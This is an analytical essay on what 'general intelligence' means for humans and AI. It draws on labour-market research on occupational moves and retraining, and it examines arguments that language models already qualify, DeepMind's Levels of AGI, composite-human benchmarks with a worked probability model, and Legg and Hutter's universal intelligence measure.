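Workers who changed occupation moved to more similar work than they would have by chance, but the difference is smaller than one might expect. A tenth of the moves covered a distance of at least 0.682, which is further than from teaching to baking. Moves also became shorter with age. Over ten years of work, the typical move shrank by about 0.16 for graduates but only about 0.03 for men with vocational training. This is roughly what Smith would have predicted, although people also stop making long moves because they have found work they like.

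Workers who lose their jobs tend to lose more pay when they move to a less similar occupation. For a graduate who loses his job after ten years in an occupation, Gathmann and Schönberg estimated a wage loss of 12.3% if he finds work in a similar occupation and 30.1% if he has to take a distant one. They based these estimates on a wage model fitted to workers whose plants had closed. The model doesn't account for the loss of a job that suited the worker particularly well, so the true losses may be larger.

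By the same estimates, human capital raises a graduate's wages by about 36% over his first ten years at work. General experience accounts for 46% of that growth, task-specific skill for 40%, and skill that is useless outside the occupation for only 14%. In the published article, Gathmann and Schönberg (2010) put the contribution of task-specific skill at up to 52% of overall wage growth. Either way, much of what people learn at work remains valuable in another occupation, provided it isn't too different from their own.

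### Broad skills underneath narrow ones

A list of shared tasks does not show which skills people have to learn first. Hosseinioun, Neffke and colleagues (2025) tried to find this out in *Skill dependencies uncover nested human capital*, using American survey data that rate, from 0 to 7, the level of each skill required in nearly a thousand occupations. They sorted 120 skills, abilities and kinds of knowledge by how widely occupations require them. Most occupations require the 31 general ones, such as oral expression, at a moderate level or higher, and hardly require the 46 specific ones, such as programming. The other 43 are intermediate.

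They inferred that one skill depends on another when occupations that require the first tend to require the second, but not vice versa. To use invented numbers, suppose that out of 100 occupations, 60 require mathematics, 10 require programming and 9 require both. Then 90% of the programming occupations require mathematics, but only 15% of the mathematical occupations require programming. From an asymmetry like this, the researchers concluded that programming depends on mathematics. Linking many such pairs produced a hierarchy in which programming depends on mathematics and systems analysis, which in turn depend on deductive and inductive reasoning.

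Some specific skills don't fit into the hierarchy. Repairing, for example, depends much less on the general skills. The researchers call skills like programming nested and skills like repairing un-nested.

An overlap in job requirements is not direct evidence of how people learn. Employers may want senior staff to be good at both negotiation and oral expression even if neither skill is a foundation for the other. Hosseinioun and colleagues repeated the analysis without management jobs and social skills, and the structure remained. They also found, in about 70 million job changes from 20 million résumés, that general and nested skills both rose over people's first five moves, with general skills rising faster at the start. But general skills kept growing even after people had specialised, so workers don't simply finish learning the foundations before specialising.

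Occupations that require more nested skills, meaning specialised skills that build on general ones, pay better, but this premium almost disappears when comparing occupations that require similar general skills. This helps to explain how people can be general and still not interchangeable. A lawyer and an engineer may have much the same general skills but be unable to do each other's work because they have built different specialised skills on them. If the lawyer retrains as an engineer, she has to learn engineering but doesn't have to learn to read, reason or explain herself.

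Skills are called "general" here because of where they are useful, not how people acquire them. English, for example, is learned but counts as a general skill in these data. The study found that recent Hispanic immigrants to the United States were often shut out of specialised jobs that depend on good English, and ended up in occupations that draw on un-nested skills. Their difficulty came from missing knowledge near the bottom of the hierarchy, not from a lack of general intelligence.

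### What happens to people who lose their jobs

People who change jobs voluntarily usually choose something they expect to be good at. Economists are therefore especially interested in displaced workers, who lose their jobs because a plant closes or a position disappears. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) counts 3.3 million Americans displaced between 2023 and 2025 after at least three years with the same employer. By January 2026, 66.1% of them were working again. Among those who had gone from one full-time job to another, about 49% earned at least as much as before, down from about 62% in the survey two years earlier.

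These figures alone are weak evidence of whether people can do new kinds of work, since many of the new jobs may have been much like the old ones. The fall of thirteen percentage points in two years also reflects the job market more than workers' abilities, which can't have changed much in that time.

In *Skill mismatch and the costs of job displacement*, Neffke, Nedelkoska and Wiederhold distinguished the skills people lack when they change occupation from the skills they no longer use. A machinist who becomes a bookkeeper has to learn accounting (a skill shortage) and no longer uses what he knows about lathes (a skill redundancy). The researchers matched displaced workers with similar workers who had kept their jobs, and found that displacement made a change of occupation eleven times as likely. Workers who mainly had to learn new skills returned fairly quickly to the earnings they would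 otherwise have had, while workers whose old skills became redundant permanently earned less. According to the Complexity Science Hub, where the research was done, people who switched occupations were still earning 16.5% less after fifteen years than if they had stayed in their old one.

Most of the lasting drop in pay after people change occupations seems to come from the value of the skills they left behind, rather than from being bad at the new work. A surgeon who retrains as a schoolteacher will take a large pay cut even if she becomes an excellent teacher. But the machinist chose bookkeeping, and may have avoided occupations he expected to find too hard, so the quick recoveries are evidence only about skills that people thought they could learn.

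Averages also hide much variation. Earlier research puts the lasting loss after displacement at 15–25% of earnings, according to a column by Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues (2025). *Adjusters and Casualties* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025), a study of German workers, found that a small number of catastrophic losses drive the average and that most people recover quickly. Even workers of the same age, sex and education who lost jobs at the same firm fared very differently. Those who lost least had quickly changed industry, occupation and especially region. Moving to another region is a weak test of mental ability, so differences in earnings after displacement are a poor guide to differences in the ability to learn.

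Workers are displaced more slowly when an entire occupation shrinks. Barth, Hoen and colleagues (2026), in *Declining Occupations and Career Outcomes in the United States*, followed more than 2.4 million American workers from 2000 to 2020. Those who started in an occupation that later contracted by at least a quarter earned about 5% less in total over the period than other workers, though they worked slightly more. This group included many who changed occupation and many who stayed. Their children's later occupations were much less closely tied to whether the parent's occupation had grown or declined. This mildly supports Smith because it suggests that people are more flexible before they specialise, but the children also had different schooling and a different job market.

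### Changing tracks after an injury

Retraining is a more direct test, because the worker sets out to learn a different role. But people who retrain differ from people who don't, which makes the two groups hard to compare. Humlum, Munch and Plato (2025), in *Changing Tracks*, dealt with this by studying Danish workers who had accidents at work and could no longer do physical jobs. Denmark suits this test because tuition is almost free and injured people who study get income support.

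Humlum, Munch and Plato also used a difference in the admissions rules. Carpenters can go straight into a bachelor's programme in construction architecture, but landscape gardeners have to finish high school before they can enter higher education. In the 2023 draft, carpenters and others with direct entry had similar school grades, previous earnings, family backgrounds and injuries to those without it, so the difference in their later outcomes is mostly an effect of access to education.

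Injured workers who retrained because they had access to retraining earned 25% more than before their injuries. Without access, the same kind of worker typically ended up on disability benefits. Moving from physical to cognitive jobs was a considerable change, but the workers chose degrees that built on their experience. A carpenter's knowledge of buildings, for example, helps him in construction architecture. The programs took three to four years, according to the American Economic Association's account of the research, which quotes Humlum as saying, "These programs are not short or cheap."

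Only about 13% of injured workers enrolled in any degree within ten years. About half of those aged 20 to 25 enrolled, and none of those over 50 did. A 55-year-old who spends four years on a degree has little time left to use it, so these figures don't show that older people can't learn new occupations. Only 6% of workers in their forties retrained, while Humlum and colleagues estimated that lifetime incomes would have been highest if around 39% had. The obstacles they examined were access to education, travel to college and money.

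*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compared Americans who took publicly funded training between 2012 and 2024 with similar people who asked for help and received only job-search assistance. Among workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, training raised earnings by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and by about $3,000 in 2022–2024. Most of the gain came from moving to less exposed occupations. Matching can't rule out that the trainees were more determined to begin with, and a shortage of workers may have made employers less choosy. Still, the trainees changed occupation and earned more, which is evidence against the idea that adults can do only the work they already know.

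### Four reasons why one person can't replace another

A pilot can't fill in for a surgeon for several reasons, the most obvious being that he doesn't know any surgery. Missing knowledge is the easiest obstacle to measure, since the distance between occupations is largely a measure of it, and retraining can remove at least some of it. It doesn't show a lack of intelligence, because even the most intelligent person knows no surgery before studying it. How quickly someone can learn what they are missing, and with how much help, does bear on their intelligence.

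He may also lack the aptitude, so that he would remain a poor surgeon even after the best available training. Whether this counts against his intelligence depends on what he lacks. Unsteady hands would disqualify him without counting against it, much as a weak back would disqualify Smith's philosopher from portering. An inability to keep track of a complicated operation would count against it, and scores on mental tests help predict job performance.

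The labour studies contain little direct evidence on aptitude. Humlum and colleagues found that workers with cognitive injuries, unlike those with physical ones, did not retrain. This fits the view that retraining draws on general mental abilities, but people with brain injuries may have many other reasons not to start a degree. No study here shows what share of the population could become competent surgeons with unlimited teaching. Medical schools reject most of the people who might fail, and others never apply.

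Credentials and trust also limit who can replace whom. A pilot who had taught himself surgery could not legally operate, and few patients would trust him to. The Danish carpenters and gardeners show how much difference these barriers can make between otherwise similar people. Credentials are partly evidence of knowledge and aptitude, so someone without one may also lack the ability to do the work. But when two people can do the same work and only one has the certificate, a measure of intelligence should ignore the difference, as it should for the surgeon waiting for a licence abroad.

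The last obstacle is time. Hosseinioun and colleagues remark that nobody can now master every skill in every field. If each of a thousand occupations took only six months to learn, learning them all would take 500 years, by which time the skills learned first would have faded and most would be obsolete. A person might therefore be able to learn any one of the thousand but not all of them. Intelligence helps, because a quick learner can fit more occupations into a life, but even someone who learned ten times as fast would need 50 years. Someone can therefore be very intelligent and still fail to master every occupation.

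### Replacement now and replacement after training

The evidence supports the third claim in the puzzle, that no human can take over arbitrary roles, if "can" means "can now". Adults move to a range of occupations, but they favour similar ones, and the penalty for moving grows as the occupations become less alike. Records of these moves probably make people look more interchangeable than they are, because new recruits usually get some training, employers may not expect full performance for months, and a move is recorded only if somebody was willing to hire the worker.

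If "can" means "can after retraining", the claim is too strong for some roles and untested for most. Some adults can learn a substantially different occupation in three or four years, and probably many more could than try. But the Danish workers chose their own degrees, usually in fields close to what they already knew, and only a minority enrolled. None of these studies assigned people to occupations at random and trained them to a fixed standard. We know that a carpenter can become a construction architect, but without such a study we don't know how many carpenters could become surgeons, or whether those who couldn't would have failed because they lacked intelligence.

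## The argument that one person's range is enough

One way to resolve the puzzle is to keep the claim that humans are generally intelligent and drop the claim that a general intelligence can fill any role. On this view, a carpenter is generally intelligent because she can measure a room, negotiate a price, read a contract, comfort a child and work out why the van won't start. She can't perform surgery, but general intelligence doesn't require that. A machine with a comparable range would be generally intelligent too, even if it couldn't fill most jobs.

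A short article in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), applies this view to language models. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks work at the University of California San Diego, in fields from philosophy to data science. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Individual humans are generally intelligent.
2. No individual human can do every cognitive task, and none is free of error.
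3. So general intelligence requires neither universality nor perfection.
4. Current language models match individual humans in breadth and depth.
5. So current language models are generally intelligent.

Johnson, who described the article for the university, says breadth here means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth means strong performance within those domains. Breadth and depth are close to generality and capability, respectively.

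The argument is valid through its third step. If every person is generally intelligent and no person is universal, then general intelligence can't require universality. The same reasoning rules out the role requirement, since no person can take over arbitrary roles either. Chen and colleagues add that other species have abilities humans lack. An octopus can control each of its eight arms independently, for example, but people don't consider humans less intelligent for lacking this ability.

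Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they are assuming humans are generally intelligent. They mention the view that nothing, humans included, has general intelligence, and set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. Chen's summary, quoted by Johnson, is conditional: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too." Someone who denies that humans are generally intelligent could accept that sentence and conclude that neither people nor language models have general intelligence.

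The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that matching an individual's breadth and depth is enough for general intelligence. That premise doesn't follow from showing that universality isn't necessary. For example, a lawyer doesn't have to know every law, but memorising as many laws as the average lawyer knows doesn't make someone a lawyer.

### The evidence for breadth

Chen and colleagues set out three tiers of evidence, each more demanding than the last. The Turing-test tier consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier consists of gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier consists of revolutionary discoveries, which very few people ever make.

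In February 2026 they judged that the best models had reached the first two tiers. In a Turing test that other San Diego researchers reported in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. Models have since done work that belongs near the top of the tiers. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists several examples, including a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum speed-ups.

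Moving up the tiers mostly adds depth, however. Proving a harder theorem doesn't mean a model can do more kinds of task. The expert tier covers several fields, so it is evidence of breadth, but a list of successes doesn't show which tasks the model fails.

Chen and colleagues reply that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. A few minutes of sensible conversation with a stranger is usually enough, but only because people share the basic features of human intelligence. Davis warned about making that assumption when giving human exams to machines. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, likewise argues that knowing an answer came from an unaided human is relevant evidence and not a bias.

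Maudlin also objects that a large enough look-up table could give all the right answers without being intelligent. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that language models are known to work by predicting the next piece of text, and that this already explains their behaviour without appealing to intelligence. If either is right, the argument fails no matter how broad the models' abilities are.

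Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, raise an objection about breadth. They argue that strong results on many benchmarks show competence at many familiar tasks, whereas general intelligence includes coping with unfamiliar ones. They cite medical tests in which models still answered correctly after testers removed key inputs, but became unstable when the questions changed slightly. If a model can answer a question about a scan without seeing the scan, its correct answer is weak evidence that it can diagnose patients.

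Two other parts of their reply are weaker. They accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI and treat economic definitions as a recent departure from its original meaning, but the earliest known definition, Gubrud's, was already about replacing people. They also cite studies from 2023 as evidence that AI can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in typical jobs, but those studies predate the steep rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index. The point about unfamiliar tasks doesn't depend on either claim.

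### Excusing the gaps

Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, found a problem in the definition itself. Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of general intelligence, as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Some of those tasks involve moving a body and responding to physical surroundings. Yet when critics object that language models have no body, Chen and colleagues call requiring one an anthropocentric bias, and point out that people would count a disembodied alien communicating by radio as intelligent. Story agrees that the alien might be intelligent, but says it would not have AGI as they defined it, because their definition is itself anthropocentric and the alien lacks abilities that humans have.

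The phrase "a human can do" makes the problem worse because it is ambiguous. If it means anything that at least one human can do, the list includes neurosurgery, simultaneous interpreting and composing fugues, and no individual can do almost all of it. Humans then don't meet the definition, which contradicts the first premise. If it means what one ordinary person can do, humans meet the definition, but Story's objection still applies, since nearly every ordinary person can pour a glass of water.

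Chen and colleagues could reply that pouring water isn't a cognitive task, but psychologists don't separate movement from cognition so neatly. Drawing on research in psychology and neuroscience, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide cognition into ten faculties in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, and they include motor control under the ability to produce outputs. In *Nature*, Chen and colleagues instead replied that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it.

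The Hawking example shows that a generally intelligent agent can lack most motor abilities, but the same argument can be made about almost any ability. David Duffy, also commenting on Daily Nous, compares language models to people with various neurological deficits, such as having no memory of earlier conversations, and doubts that such deficits would stop a person from being generally intelligent. That is plausible for each deficit separately. But a patient who can't form memories can walk and see, and Hawking could remember what he had said the day before. If a system has all of these gaps at once, the intelligence of patients who each have only some of them is not much evidence that the system is generally intelligent.

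Chen and colleagues also excuse a lack of initiative. They accept that current models don't form independent goals, and compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered accurately but only when asked. Will Conner, a critic in the same discussion, thinks they dismiss the problem too quickly, because general intelligence may require forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and carrying knowledge from one domain to another. Even if an oracle could be intelligent, it couldn't do tasks that require acting without being asked. For example, the San Francisco shop's AI had to notice when the rent was due without a prompt, as part of its job.

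None of these objections suggests that a generally intelligent agent has to be universal, so the argument against the role requirement stands. The argument that language models already qualify is incomplete. Chen and colleagues would still need to count a model's gaps together, compare the total with the gaps of actual individuals, and say how large a total is too large. They reasonably concede that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but applying even an arbitrary threshold requires a count. Without one, it is hard to improve on the conclusion of *Turing cycles*, a philosopher's blog post about the article, that human-level intelligence is a "grab bag of abilities" and that the answer is yes in one sense and no in another.

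### A standard assembled from many people

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI is an attempt to state such a threshold. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rate performance on five levels and classify each system as either narrow or general. These are the levels as revised in September 2025:

| Level | Performance required | Example of a narrow system |
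|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | AlphaGo |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold |

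In 2023 Morris and colleagues proposed rating a general system by the level it reaches on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They rated ChatGPT as Emerging AGI because it was competent at short essays and simple programs but not at most other tasks. They thought Competent AGI best matched several earlier definitions, including Legg's, and that the definition in OpenAI's Charter was closer to Exceptional AGI.

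The scale divides performance finely but breadth into only two categories. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives generality its own levels, which are better for comparing the breadth of general systems.

A greater difficulty is that the "skilled adults" are different people for different tasks. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English writing is compared with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Suppose a test consists of translating a Portuguese letter, closing a company's accounts and repairing a faulty program. The system has to match the median translator, the median accountant and the median programmer. A typical accountant who knows no Portuguese and can't program would reach the 50th percentile on one task and come last on the other two. Each part of this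 composite human standard comes from real people, but hardly anyone meets all of it.

Morris and colleagues partly recognise this. They decline to say what percentage of tasks a system must pass, but expect it to be very high and probably not 100%, because individual humans also have uneven abilities and are still generally intelligent. This is the same reasoning as in *Nature*, but it excuses only a few failures, and the accountant fails two tasks out of three.

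Legg has since made the list of tasks easier. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI*, he distinguishes "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, from "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human cognition, including new scientific theories and symphonies. Full AGI is a standard for humanity as a whole. Most people could attempt the tasks on the list for minimal AGI, but Legg would also require that teams of people with full access to the system search for weak points for months and find none. Any particular person would probably fail that test if a team had months to study them.

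How well the system must do these ordinary tasks also matters. Marcus's *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent* quotes a post in which Legg asked for better than typical human performance on virtually all of them. That standard sounds modest, since being slightly better than typical would be enough.

### The chance of being above average at everything

Suppose a test covers ten abilities and compares each person with all adults, which is more lenient than a comparison with skilled adults. Half of adults are above the median on any one ability. If the abilities are independent, the chance of being above the median on all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

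Mental abilities aren't independent, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. So suppose instead that the scores are jointly normal, meaning roughly that they follow bell curves and vary together in a regular way, and that every pair has a correlation of 0.5. Rinott and Rotar (2001), in *A remark on quadrant normal probabilities in high dimensions*, study the probability that *t* equally correlated normal scores all fall below a given limit. When the limit is the median and the correlation is 0.5, the integral for this probability reduces to

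*∫ Φ(x)ᵗ dΦ(x) = 1/(t + 1)*

where *Φ(x)* is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The curve is symmetrical, so the chance of being above the median on all *t* abilities is the same. For ten abilities it is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

The chance that a person is above the median on all ten abilities is easier to find without the integral. Each score can be treated as the sum of a shared part, which is the same for all ten of a person's abilities, and a separate part that varies just as much. The person is above the median on an ability when the separate part is greater than minus the shared part. They are above the median on all ten when every separate part exceeds that number, which is drawn from the same bell curve. Each of these eleven independent draws is equally likely to be the lowest, so the chance is 1 in 11.

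The same model gives the share of people who would meet other standards:

| Standard | If abilities are independent | If every pair is correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Above the bottom tenth on all ten | 35% | 60% |
| Above the median on at least six | 38% | 45% |
| Above the median on at least nine | 1.1% | 18% |
| Above the median on all ten | 0.1% | 9% |
| In the top tenth on all ten | 1 in 10 billion | About 1 in 600 |

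Real abilities won't fit either column exactly, but the pattern doesn't depend on the details. "Human level at everything" is a much higher bar than the level of a typical human. Even requiring people to score above the bottom tenth on every ability would exclude 40% of them in the more favourable case. Testing more abilities excludes more people, although their intelligence hasn't changed. With 99 equally correlated abilities, only 1 person in 100 is above the median on all of them.

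The figures would be lower for learned skills if the comparison group were people who have those skills. Most people have never learned to program, so they would fall below the median programmer whatever their general ability.

Body measurements show a similar pattern. Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, examined 4,063 United States Air Force men and found that none was average on all ten measurements, according to *A contemporary investigation into anthropometric dimensions and applications for design*. The two cases differ because being close to average on ten measures is less likely than being above average on ten, but in both, few people or none meet a standard built from ordinary values.

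The calculation also affects how to read a machine's scores. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, on each of their ten faculties. They write that a system above the median on all ten can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. This is true for each faculty, but the half is made up of different people each time. Suppose a system scores exactly at the median on all ten, and people's scores on any two faculties have a correlation of 0.5. Out of every 11 people, only 1 scores below the system on all ten faculties, 1 scores above it on all ten, and the other 9 score above it on some and below it on others.

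The same bar is therefore too high as a condition for general intelligence, because 10 out of 11 people would fail it. It is also too low to show that a system can stand in for half the population, because 10 out of 11 people could still do something better than a system that meets it. Burnell and colleagues' stricter profile, in which a system reaches the 99th percentile on every faculty, comes much closer to showing that, because at most 10% of people could beat such a system at anything on the list, however the abilities are correlated.

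### One person or many, one system or several

A composite standard compares one machine with a population. This comparison is useful to a government that wants to know whether AI could do most of a country's office work, but not to someone who asks whether a machine is as general as one person.

Genewein and colleagues use both units. They describe AGI as roughly as intelligent as a single human, then specify median human performance on most cognitive tasks, citing the Competent level of Morris and colleagues. As the accountant example shows, these standards differ. For superintelligence, they switch to groups, requiring a system to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. They set the bar this high partly to avoid distinguishing precisely between individuals and collectives, since one such system might consist of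 millions of instances running in parallel.

They fix the date at 2010 because a person's range depends on what other people have made. With no limit on technology, humans could pass any test by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answers. The University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* goes further and calls collective capacity the foundation of human intelligence. A carpenter does owe her language, arithmetic and tape measure to other people, but she can use them alone, whereas she can't use a surgeon's skill without calling a surgeon. A test of one person can therefore allow books and tools but not colleagues.

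Burnell and colleagues apply a similar rule to machines. They recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and nobody uses the bare model. They admit that this makes the system's measured intelligence depend on the software around the model, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. A history test also stops measuring memory if the system can search the internet. Their remedy is to give the human participants the same tools.

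This works for calculators and search engines, but not when the tool is another agent. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe a "patchwork AGI", a group of agents that is general although none of its members is. In their example, one agent accepts a request for a financial report. It sends a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trends, and then writes the summary. No member could produce the report alone. Tomašev and colleagues would call a network a patchwork AGI once it routinely solved such tasks across enough cognitive domains. In a weaker sense, they would also count a network that hired people for narrow jobs, if the agents set the goals and coordinated the work.

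Watching for broad abilities in networks of specialists makes sense for safety, since a network can do harm whether or not any member is general. But a network's range doesn't show how general its members are, so it should be compared with a hospital's range rather than a person's. A hospital can remove an appendix, balance its books and cook lunch, but that doesn't make its accountant a more general thinker than other accountants.

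Some researchers think progress will come from groups of AI agents. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) argues that groups, rather than individuals, drive innovation, and proposes arranging agents like a laboratory, with a manager, coders and reviewers. *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* (2026) argues for systems of several agents, partly because no single model leads on every benchmark. That may be a good reason to combine models, but it doesn't show that each one lacks generality, since no person leads at everything either.

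Several agents may also be copies of one model. If the copies are identical, any one of them could in principle have done each part of the work, and running a thousand of them adds speed but not breadth. If the developer has trained each copy for a different job, the copies resemble identical twins who became a surgeon and a pilot. Because they share a genome, either twin could have learned the other's job, but neither can do it now. Genewein and colleagues draw a related distinction about AIXI, a theoretical agent that learns to do well in any computable environment. They say that because AIXI is a learning algorithm, it should be compared with a model's architecture and training method, not with a trained model. A tester who counts all the specialised copies as one system is likewise measuring what a design can become, and should compare it with what a person could have become, or with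 both twins together.

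## The argument that humans are not general either

Another way to resolve the puzzle is to give up the claim that humans are generally intelligent. A standard of generality might then be right even if no human meets it.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that humans are not general in any meaningful way. Their co-author Yann LeCun is a Turing Award winner and Meta's former chief AI scientist. They hold that evolution fitted people to the tasks that mattered for survival in the physical world, such as moving about and using their hands. These tasks feel easy to us but are very hard for engineers to reproduce, while computers play chess extremely well even though it feels hard to us. AI researchers call this contrast Moravec's paradox. If a task feels easy because our ancestors needed it, our sense of difficulty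 is a bad guide to how wide our range of abilities is.

Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever. Carlsen is no match for the best programs, and writing a program that can beat him is no longer particularly difficult. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans are bad at it. They think people overlook such limits because humans can't perceive their own blind spots. LeCun made the same point in Delhi in February 2026, saying that "we can only imagine problems we ourselves can understand", according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*.

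When people call humans general, they may mean that an ordinary educated adult can plan, reason abstractly, move around and make sense of what she sees. Or they may mean that humans can specialise in anything, including medicine, plumbing and advanced mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues object that both descriptions define generality in human terms and then treat humans as the model of it. This is a fair complaint about some definitions, because if "general" just means "able to do what people do", people are general by definition.

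Carlsen is a poor example, though, because losing to a computer shows a limit on his capability, not on his generality. A chess player who loses to a program can still drive, cook and help a child with spelling, so the player's range is much wider than the program's. If being good at a task means matching the best possible agent, then hardly anyone is good at chess, and today's programs aren't either if better ones are possible.

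The blind-spot argument is harder to assess, since people can't list problems they can't imagine. But LeCun's own examples of human weakness, such as route planning and solving equations, are problems that people understand well enough to write programs that solve them.

Goldfeder and colleagues reject the definition in OpenAI's Charter, along with most others, and don't use their argument to defend the role test. They want researchers to pursue "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead, measured by how fast a system learns new tasks.

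### Tasks that no human can learn

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had already argued that human-level intelligence differs from general intelligence. In *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (2021), he imagines a company that announces a human-level AI. A customer asks it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise a phone number. It fails at both, and the company replies that most people would too.

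Yampolskiy defines an agent as general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. By this definition, humans are not general if some other agent can learn even one thing that no human can. His candidates include estimating what someone's face looks like from their voice, working out a password from the sound of typing, and telling from an image of someone's retina whether they smoke. In 2021, narrow AI systems could do all of these to some extent.

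He also quotes a thought experiment by LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cut them in a newborn baby and reconnected them in a random but fixed order. The brain would receive the same information as before, but signals from neighbouring points in the scene would no longer arrive next to each other. LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the connections in the visual cortex are mostly local. No one has done the experiment, but it illustrates how a brain can have a built-in assumption about the world and learn badly when that assumption is false.

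A person may be able to get around a limit like this by using other parts of her mind. The AI researcher François Chollet asked whether a human brain could learn to control an octopus's body. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) grants that the part of the brain that controls movement might be too specialised, but argues that people at a console could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot, just as they learn to fly aeroplanes, which their ancestors never did. Yampolskiy's claim is about people without computers, so he excludes this kind of help, and his list of impossible tasks is longer than it would be in a test that allowed tools.

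Even with tools, there will be things that no person can learn, so humans aren't general by Yampolskiy's definition. But the definition is extremely strict. One scent that dogs could learn to recognise and people couldn't smell would be enough to stop every human from being general. Yampolskiy accepts that a general intelligence would then be the same thing as a superintelligence. Most people want the word "general" to describe something less rare.

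### A score over every computable environment

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to define intelligence without using humans as the model. They informally defined it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent chooses actions, and the environment responds with observations and rewards.

In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show. Suppose a correct guess pays 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third, and so on, so that the total can't exceed 1. An agent that always guesses one head is right half the time and earns 1/2 on average, while an agent that always guesses two heads earns 1/4. Universal intelligence is a weighted sum of such results over all environments:

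*Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)*, summed over every *μ* in *E*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *π* | The agent |
| *μ* | An environment, including the rewards that set its goal |
| *E* | All environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| *V(π, μ)* | The total reward the agent can expect in environment *μ* |
| *K(μ)* | The Kolmogorov complexity of *μ*, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it |
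| *Υ(π)* | The agent's universal intelligence |

An environment's weight halves with each extra bit in its description, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward agents for preferring simple explanations, as intelligence tests do. A person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 is expected to answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

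Suppose, for example, that there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 4 and 20 bits, and that the last one was chess. Their weights would be 1/4, 1/16 and about 1/1,000,000. A perfect chess program that got no reward in the other two would score about 0.000001. A crude learner that got half the reward in each of the two simple environments and none at chess would score 0.156. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, below a basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

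Their remarks on people are much more tentative. They describe the human brain as "quite specialised", because much of it processes sensory information, and wonder whether people would score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms. They say this is hard to know without experiments.

A low human score on Legg and Hutter's measure would be weak evidence about how well people do their jobs. The measure gives less weight to environments that take more bits to describe, and a law office, with its clients, statutes and office politics, takes far more bits than a coin game. If it takes 1,000 bits more, it counts 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less. A person's ability to do nearly every job in the economy would then hardly affect the score, so an agent could pass the role test and score low on the measure, or the reverse.

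Nobody can calculate the score exactly. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) traces the difficulty to the halting problem. Finding the shortest program that produces a description requires checking all the shorter programs, but some of them run forever, and no general method can identify every program that will never stop. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore treats the original measure as a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Testers can estimate the score by generating random environments and weighting the agent's results by the length of each environment's program, as Legg and Hutter suggested.

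The score also depends on the programming language used to measure length. The rules of chess take many lines in most languages, but someone could design one in which a single one-bit instruction meant "play chess". Chess would then have a weight of 1/2, and Deep Blue would get a very high score. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the language can change how agents rank. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the language is simple, but they found no elegant way to pick the correct language. So even a measure designed to be free of human bias requires someone to decide how much each task counts.

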